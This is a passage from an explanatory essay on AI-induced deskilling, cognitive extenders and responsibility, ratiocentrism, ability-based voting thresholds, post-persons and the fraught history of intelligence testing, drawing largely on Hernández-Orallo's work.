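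Other trials studied people learning something new. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with almost 1,000 high school students. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor however they liked earned practice grades 48% higher than the control group's, but scored 17% lower than that group in a later exam without the tutor. In another trial, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without. These students and developers failed to gain an ability, which may be as serious for a school as losing one, but is different from the analyst's loss of 15 points.

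Doctors are a closer parallel because they have the skill before they use AI. *Brainrot* (2026) discusses a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared the quality of colonoscopies before and after endoscopists were exposed to AI. The researchers linked the deskilling they found to doctors relying too much on AI recommendations and becoming less motivated, focused and responsible.

The long-term evidence is much weaker. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), no study as of March 2026 had followed the same people through several years of AI use while measuring their attention or writing ability. Surveys link heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that they do not establish a decline. People who dislike thinking hard may simply use AI more.

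The tool's design seems to matter. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help stopped. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to ask. The suggested remedies are to have users try first, delay the help or give only partial hints. In the school experiment, a version of the tutor with more structured support reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

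Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that regulators certify an extender by studying a variety of people while it works and, most importantly, when it changes or stops working. They also want developers to design extenders that can be removed without disabling the user. A regulator following this advice would have rejected the analyst's tool, or at least demanded changes, despite her score of 80.

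Measuring the unaided score, however, requires taking the tool away, and Vold and Hernández-Orallo suspect that this will become difficult and perhaps unethical as people come to depend on it. For patients, they suggest planned, temporary removal, much as people with hearing aids take them out to find out how well they hear unaided. This would also teach users the limits of their own abilities.

### Interference and responsibility

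If an extender is part of someone's mind, changing it without permission is more than a breach of a software contract. On a strict reading of this thesis, Vold and Hernández-Orallo compare modifying an extender to modifying a brain. They want manufacturers to get informed consent before updating a product, discontinuing it or accessing its data. In the 2019 paper, they add that nobody should lose an extender because they can no longer afford it.

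Heersmink argues that a tool's moral status rises with how much a person depends on it and how closely it is integrated with their thinking. He recognises that if using tools weakens people's own abilities, they become more dependent on the tools, which raises the tools' moral status. The analyst therefore has a stronger claim to keep her tool at 45 than she had at 60, and a manufacturer could strengthen its customers' claims by making them more dependent. Requiring consent for changes is also awkward, since a user might refuse an update that fixes a dangerous fault. These difficulties are a good reason to test whether a tool can be removed safely while people do not yet depend on it.

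Responsibility is harder to assign. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask who is to blame when a doctor extended by a diagnosis system makes a mistake. They fear that manufacturers will put the responsibility on users, as software licences usually do, and that companies will get round bans on autonomous systems by using extended people who are there mainly to satisfy the rule.

For Telakivi and colleagues, the answer depends on how the tool affects its user's capacity to choose freely, weigh moral reasons and act on them. They imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions without a helmet that detects them. With it, he can fairly take responsibility for how he responds when he has upset someone. They also imagine Reko, whose assistant plans his day so thoroughly that his choices are no longer really his own, which reduces his responsibility. They treat the helmet as part of Riku, but the assistant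 as something that suppresses Reko. They justify this difference by arguing that only what gives a moral agent these capacities belongs to the agent, and that the helmet does this while the assistant doesn't.

The doctor could be in either position. A doctor who can spot the system's error but doesn't check is plainly at fault. Another may have lost that ability after years of working with the system, and comparing an unaided test with an earlier one could show this. If the hospital required the doctor to use the system every day and never tested how the doctor performed without it, much of the blame should fall on the hospital.

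## Should measured abilities affect a being's moral and legal standing?

How much blame a doctor deserves for a mistake can depend on what the doctor can still do unaided. In chapter 17 of *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo considers a much broader role for measurements of ability, including whether they should help decide who counts as a person and who may vote.

### Ratiocentrism

In *Rooting for Ratiocentrism*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) explores what he calls the perhaps politically incorrect position of "using intelligence as a reference, instead of humanity". He contrasts this ratiocentrism with the views he thinks dominate today, anthropocentrism and biocentrism, which take humanity and life as their respective references. Faced with a newborn baby, an oak tree and a very able machine, an anthropocentrist would put the baby first, a biocentrist would count the oak as well, and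 a strict ratiocentrist would start with the machine.

He begins with the concept of a person and then raises several questions:

- Is it better for intelligence to stay spread across many separate, independent minds?
- Should a being's behavioural features decide whether it holds certain rights, for example the vote?
- Should everyone then have a right to enhancement, and a right to refuse it?
- How necessary is measurement for keeping an equilibrium?

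Hernández-Orallo uses "behavioural features" to mean personality traits as well as cognitive abilities, so a rule of this kind might consider someone's impulsiveness along with their reasoning. He worries that intelligence will be unequally distributed, so the equilibrium is probably a balance of cognitive power.

Hernández-Orallo writes that he cannot demonstrate that ratiocentric scenarios are more likely or better than others, and that he is more sceptical here than in the rest of the book. He discusses them because, if they came about, evaluating cognitive abilities would matter far more than it does now. His questions are not proposals, although the chapter opens with the mathematician Claude Shannon saying that he is rooting for the machines.

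### The case for ability profiles

The best argument for using ability profiles is that they allow one standard for everyone. In the book's *Preface*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) describes a universal perspective that replaces the human yardstick and treats living things as particular cases. He is writing about measurement, but the same approach in ethics would mean that if some form of treatment depends on an ability, a person, an ape and a program with that ability should all receive it.

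Measuring abilities could matter in animal research. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) notes that scientists would probably test powerful cognitive enhancements on other primates before offering them to people. If the tests worked, the animals might acquire capacities comparable to those of human persons. They would then have the rights of persons, including the right not to be experimented on. A law based only on species would let the experiment continue, and the animals would look the same as before, but a profile of their abilities would give the researchers a reason to stop.

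Another argument is that informal judgements of people are often unfair. In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo says that human judges have many biases and that people seldom examine their decisions with data. A model trained on those decisions reproduces the biases, but it lets researchers measure them. Similarly, someone who receives a low score can ask to see the test and challenge it, which is harder with an official's impression.

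The law already relies on such tests to some extent. Hernández-Orallo mentions their use in certifying severe intellectual disability and in forensic psychiatry, and notes that critics still attack both uses as potentially discriminatory. But legal standing doesn't always depend on abilities. A company, for example, is a legal person so that it can own property and be held liable for its debts. A legislature could give an AI system legal personality for the same practical reasons without deciding whether its interests matter.

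### A threshold for the vote

Suppose a country gives the vote to anyone who scores at least 50 on a reasoning test. The enhanced person below is the analyst from the earlier example, who scores 80 with her AI tool and 45 without it. The other scores are invented.

| Candidate | Score | Vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 60 | Yes |
| Twelve-year-old child | 52 | Yes |
| Adult with an intellectual disability | 30 | No |
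| Enhanced person | 80 or 45 | Only with the tool |
| AI system with a thousand copies | 90 each | A thousand times |

The ordinary adult passes comfortably, but an adult who scored 51 might fail after a bad night's sleep. The child also passes, which may be a point in the rule's favour, since an age limit is a crude substitute for a test of ability. However, the score doesn't measure whether the child would vote independently of their parents.

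The adult with an intellectual disability loses the vote, although government decisions about care, housing and benefits may affect them more than most people. Their low score is evidence that they may need help to understand the ballot, not that their interests count for less. If the country lets the analyst use her tool, it should also let this person have a human helper, who might raise their score above 50.

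The analyst can vote only while she subscribes to the tool. The company that sells it could therefore disenfranchise customers like her by withdrawing it shortly before an election. Testing her without the tool would avoid this, but would exclude her even though she reasons well with it in daily life.

The AI copies are the hardest case because they all have the same profile, and a profile doesn't measure how many individuals there are. If each copy gets a vote, anyone who can afford enough computers can win an election. If they share one vote, the rule may become unfair as the copies have different experiences and start to disagree. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, raises the reverse possibility of a single consciousness spread across several human bodies. Hernández-Orallo's question about keeping intelligence among many *independent* individuals is relevant to both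 cases, but independence depends on how minds relate to each other, so testing each mind separately would miss it.

A full profile would be fairer than a single score because it could show whether someone can follow an argument, remember what a party promised and compare two policies. Somebody would still have to choose which abilities count, set the threshold and explain why the vote should depend on ability at all. Blodgett-Ford recalls that the American colonists rebelled partly because they paid taxes without being represented, and someone can pay taxes or suffer under a bad law whatever their score.

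Testing would also change once votes depended on it. In *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) considered whether intelligence could be estimated from people's online activity without their noticing. He cites a study that predicted intelligence from people's "likes", with a correlation of 0.39. Liking thunderstorms or curly fries was among the best signs of a high score. If the scores were normally distributed and the threshold were the median, predictions with that correlation would misclassify about 37% of people.

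Hernández-Orallo did not conclude that the method was viable. People could add "science" to their likes to seem more intelligent, or let a bot handle some of their conversations. Developers could build bots to fool the estimate, and a bot assembled from pieces of intelligent people's behaviour might score well without being intelligent. A supervised exam would be harder to cheat on, but every political party would have a motive to coach its supporters.

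### Intelligence or sentience?

Many philosophers would object that ratiocentrism uses the wrong reference point. A dog can suffer, and this seems to be a reason not to hurt it, however badly it does on a reasoning test. On the Interests Model, which the philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends, all sentient beings have the same moral status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that someone who accepts this model can still save a human before a dog, but not on the grounds that the human has higher moral status.

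Abilities would still matter on this view, because they affect what a being has an interest in. Someone who can plan ten years ahead has more to lose from an early death than an animal that cannot think about next week. Abilities also matter for responsibility, since it makes little sense to blame a being that can't understand what it did. But a profile cannot establish that a being has any interests. Even if an AI system outperformed everyone on every scale, people could still reasonably disagree about whether it feels anything.

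Some researchers keep the measurement of abilities separate from questions of moral and legal standing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes detailed behavioural profiles of AI systems for deciding when to trust them, and explicitly leaves aside whether a model merits personhood. Hernández-Orallo's book connects the two subjects, and one of its main questions is whether behavioural features are enough to characterise personhood. He also considers things other than intelligence morally relevant. He told Steffen that it might be unethical to create a new animal by mixing species, because the animal might suffer.

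In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Jeff McMahan describes how philosophers have used people with severe cognitive limitations in arguments about animals. Most of us believe that sacrificing these people for others' benefit is as wrong as sacrificing anyone else. If some animals have similar abilities, it seems inconsistent to treat those animals so much worse. A ratiocentrist who applies a single standard has to give those animals more protection or those people less. A standard based on sentience would avoid this problem, because both groups can suffer, but it would also require much better treatment for many animals that nobody thinks are intelligent.

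### Could anyone rank above a person?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that abilities matter for moral status only up to a point. He defines a person as a being with practical rationality, which includes being able to hold others to account and answer for one's own actions. Everyone who has enough of this capacity has the same status. On this view, a profile could show that a being had become a person, but scores above the threshold would be irrelevant, so an enhanced genius would still be a person with the same rights as everyone else.

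Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there could also be "post-persons", whose moral status is higher than ours. He accepts that moderate differences in rationality don't matter, since we treat people as equals even though some reason much better than others. But he borrows from Thomas Douglas a distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold changes a being's status. Moderate improvements above a weak one don't either, but a large enough one might. Agar compares this to a language school, where students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability, but one who improved enough would move up to the advanced class. The equality we observe among people fits either kind of threshold, because no human is far enough above the rest to show which kind it is.

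Buchanan's best reply is that nobody can say what the higher status would consist of. If persons are already inviolable, it is hard to see how anyone could be more so. McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town, so saving enough lives can justify sacrificing a person. The number of lives needed might be higher for a post-person.

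Agar also thinks we should expect the higher status to be hard to describe. If it depends on a form of reasoning that we lack, we can't fully understand it. He proposes that we defer to sincere beings of much greater intelligence, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. He argues from the categories we know that such beings would probably recognise a higher status. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more, so he infers that there is probably a fourth category above persons.

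Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, reply that rocks have no moral status. The two remaining categories, animals and persons, don't form a series, because animals get their status from sentience and persons get theirs from reasoning. They therefore give no reason to think that still better reasoning would create another category. This seems right, and it removes most of the evidence for post-persons, although it doesn't show that post-persons are impossible.

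The comparison with mathematicians is also flawed because a student can check many of a mathematician's proofs and has little reason to suspect a selfish motive, whereas beings who claimed to rank above us would benefit from our agreement. DeGrazia applies this objection to us, arguing that post-persons would be as justified in placing themselves above persons as we are in placing ourselves above animals. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012) counters that he has given no reason to doubt that all persons are equal.

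Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they are possible, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to create such needy beings. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the possibility of post-persons but rejects Agar's conclusion. Jesse Gray argues instead that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ours. Given this disagreement about what a very high score would mean, it would be reckless to let such a score reduce anyone else's rights.

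### The history of intelligence testing

Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that human psychometrics has always been controversial. He mentions the continuing disputes over its use to compare groups, choose employees and route children through school, and writes that uses in birth control and eugenics have been "expelled from political correctness". That phrase is rather mild for this history. *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) recounts that twentieth-century eugenicists used early intelligence tests to oppress ethnic minorities and marginalised groups. Stephen Cave, in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces how people used the concept of intelligence to justify patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. Hernández-Orallo had cited Cave's work on intelligence and domination in his 2017 blog post.

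The history of voting in the United States suggests that reducing cultural bias in tests isn't enough to prevent discrimination. This weakens a reply open to ratiocentrists, that these were bad tests in the hands of prejudiced people and that less biased ones would be fairer. Blodgett-Ford describes how Southern states used literacy tests, among other devices, to keep Black citizens from voting. Some states exempted the descendants of men who could vote before 1867, which spared white voters the test. A perfectly accurate test would not have helped, because officials had chosen the rules to produce the result they wanted. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned making the vote depend on literacy, education or passing an interpretation test, and the invented threshold of 50 would revive that kind of rule.

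Enhancement would give those in power another opportunity to exclude people. Blodgett-Ford warns that if enhancements became common, people without them might come to be seen as disabled and lose the vote. This could weaken one of the two rights in Hernández-Orallo's question, the right to refuse enhancement. If voters gradually raised the ability threshold for voting as their own abilities improved, anyone who refused enhancement could lose their political rights, and the other right, to enhancement, would not help them. The right to refuse is worth much more if the vote doesn't depend on abilities, and Blodgett-Ford starts from the hypothesis that all humans, enhanced or not, should have a direct vote.

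Measurement could still help keep a balance of power without deciding who votes. A government could use ability profiles to see which AI systems or groups were gaining an advantage over everyone else, and then limit them. Someone could abuse this too, but a mistake would do less harm to the people with the lowest scores.

### Building minds beyond ours

In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo says that systems much more powerful than humans are not inevitable. People have to decide whether to build them and, since many kinds are possible, which ones. He thinks building them might be dangerous and might also be unethical, because "we're essentially creating new beings". The possibility that a system could suffer therefore matters before anyone builds it, when there is nothing yet to measure.

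He also says that existential risk has less to do with systems getting out of control than with human disagreement about the future. People will have to decide whether to remain as they are, whether to create other kinds of mind and whether to grant them rights. He raises the choice between preserving *Homo sapiens* on Earth for millions of years "as a reserve" and letting the species turn into something else. He expects geopolitical conflict over such decisions and says that politicians will have to discuss them.

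Better measurement could resolve some of these disagreements. If one side thinks an AI system understands its situation and the other thinks it only repeats phrases, good tests might show who is closer to the truth. But two people could accept every score and still disagree about the system's rights, because one bases rights on reasoning and the other on suffering. Disagreement and loss of control are also probably not separate risks, since a country that regards an AI system as a person might give it freedoms that its neighbours consider dangerous.

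Hernández-Orallo signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Although he calls himself an optimist and doesn't think such a catastrophe especially likely, he told Steffen he worries because nobody can estimate the probability. Scientists know from past impacts that a large asteroid hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, but AI has no comparable record. He thinks that when a danger is this serious and its probability this uncertain, people should put more effort into understanding it, even if they believe the probability is low.
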